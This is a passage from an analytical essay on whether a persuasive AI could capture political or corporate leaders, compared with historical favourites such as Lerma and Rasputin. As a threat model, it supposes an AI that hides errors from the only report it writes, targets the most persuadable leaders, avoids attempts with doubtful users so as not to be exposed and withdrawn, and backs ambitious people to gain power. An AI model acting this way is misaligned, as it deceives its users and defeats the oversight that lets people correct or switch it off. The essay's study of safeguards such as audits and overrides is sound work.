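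The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month, and Amodei says he opposes one too. He accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control without changing what they were building. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

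Other people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation a "silent consensus". He said in a Harvard lecture that people share it because they think a handover is inevitable, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball rejects the idea and thinks its supporters have overestimated how quickly AI will displace people. He notes in the published version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), that these are his own views. Someone who builds AI at a large company told the writer Ruxandra Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative. Teslo writes in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that she found this attitude common in San Francisco, though she had lived there for only three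 weeks.

These are mostly anecdotes and anonymous reports, so they don't show how many executives would defer to an AI on an important decision. But they suggest that an AI might meet less resistance from some of them than a human favourite would, because an executive who already thinks AI will inevitably take charge doesn't need much persuading to let it.

Whether this would be capture depends on what people know and whether they can change their minds. If a hospital lets an AI set drug doses, has independent doctors check the results and can switch the AI off at any time, it is delegating, even if no human chooses another dose for ten years. Most of Amodei's example tasks are similar. The hospital's arrangement starts to look like capture if the AI also writes the only report on dosing errors and leaves some out, because the hospital would then keep using it without knowing the best reason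 to stop. It would also be capture if the hospital had relied on the AI's advice when deciding to adopt it, and the AI had hidden a serious fault.

If people permanently handed decisions to an AI, nobody could take those decisions back, so the handover wouldn't be delegation. If they understood this and agreed anyway, it would be more like a king's abdication, and it wouldn't be capture. An abdication may be wise or foolish, but it isn't necessarily the result of deception. However, people can discover a deception after they have lost the power to do anything about it.

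How often a leader overrules the AI is one useful sign of whether the leader is still in control. Philip III sometimes followed other ministers against Lerma, which is good evidence that he hadn't given up control. An office that never overrules its AI may simply have an excellent one, but it should at least check a few of the decisions against the original papers.

### Choosing the most open target

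A persuader who can approach fifty people is much more likely to capture one of them than to capture a particular person chosen in advance. A rare AI has few users, so it seems to lack this advantage, but it can make up for that if those users are unusually open to persuasion. Guests at the Unification Church's workshops were much more likely to join than people who only visited one of its centres, because the guests had already shown an interest. Similarly, a leader who goes to some trouble to get access to a rare AI probably already thinks highly of it.

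An average success rate can hide large differences between people. If an AI could capture 2 per cent of leaders, it might have a 2 per cent chance with each of them, in which case choosing targets carefully wouldn't help. Or it might have a 50 per cent chance with one leader in 25 and no chance with the rest. An AI that could identify the vulnerable leaders would then be 25 times as likely to succeed as one that chose at random. Lerma may have chosen a more vulnerable target in this way when he gave up on Philip II and turned to a seven-year-old boy.

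A failed attempt would also set an AI back more than it does most swindlers. Chikli's gang could call the next person after each refusal, and most of the targets never heard about one another. If a minister published a transcript in which an AI had tried to manipulate her, every user of the same system would have reason to distrust it, and the developer could withdraw it everywhere at once. An AI could reduce this risk by never trying anything obviously improper with a user who seemed doubtful. It would then make fewer attempts, and its advantage over a human persuader would come mainly from choosing the right people to manipulate.

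### Harm before anyone reverses it

Institutions sometimes correct a leader's decision within hours, as South Korea's National Assembly did when it ended martial law. Narayanan and Kapoor want to build similar protection into AI systems, with automatic cut-outs that stop them when something goes wrong and designs that let people reverse the systems' actions. These are good ideas for a system that acts by itself. They help less when the AI only gives advice, because a person then carries out the decision through the usual channels and it looks like any other.

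Some decisions also can't be reversed. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. A company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download can't get the copies back. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their optimism doesn't apply to the decisions where briefly capturing a leader could do the most harm.

Even so, a persuader would find it harder to get these decisions than to get money. A president who has never considered a nuclear strike is probably much harder to persuade than a rich man who would like to help free some hostages. The danger is greater when a leader is already close to doing something drastic, because a persuader may need to change her mind only a little. Often this will mean pushing her towards something she already half wanted, which won't always count as capture.

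### Whether society would resist

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument with a friend who thought the market for power is mostly efficient. In an efficient market, easy profits don't last because other people soon find them. Similarly, if there were an easy way to gain power by persuasion, ambitious people would already be using it and their rivals would have learned to stop them. The friend added that a hacker can take over a computer suddenly, but societies notice strange new threats and push back.

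The author replied that a few people have gained enormous power anyway, so an AI could do it by helping someone like them. It wouldn't have to know in advance who would succeed, because it could support several ambitious people and then concentrate on whoever made the most progress. He also thinks that AI will cause enough disruption, such as mass unemployment, to create the kind of crisis that dictators have exploited. He expects that a very capable AI would have faster routes to power, and describes this one only to show that a route exists.

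History partly supports both of them. Almost every favourite eventually met resistance. Rivals turned Philip III against Lerma, a discontented officer stabbed Buckingham, and monarchists killed Rasputin. But by then Lerma and Rasputin had each been influential for many years. In these cases resistance did much more to shorten a persuader's influence than to prevent it. We can't tell how many would-be favourites it stopped at the start, because they left few records.

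Resistance also depends on people noticing the influence. Favourites were hard to miss, because they collected titles and found jobs for their relatives. An AI that openly took over a ministry would attract even more attention. Mills reports that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, has already cited the Book of Genesis to argue that people, not machines, were meant to rule the Earth. But Swedes could object to Kristersson's use of ChatGPT only because he had told them about it. A leader who consulted an AI privately and presented its advice as her own might provoke no reaction.

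Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, and want to use audits, regulation, financial controls and human oversight to stop that capability from turning into power. These are more dependable than public anger. The historical cases suggest that such controls work best when a decision has to pass through several people who are free to say no. The fake defence minister did badly with large companies and better with rich individuals who could approve a transfer themselves. The Bronfman sisters could also approve their own payments, which let them cover Keith Raniere's trading losses. Theranos's directors could do little to restrain Holmes once she controlled nearly all the votes.
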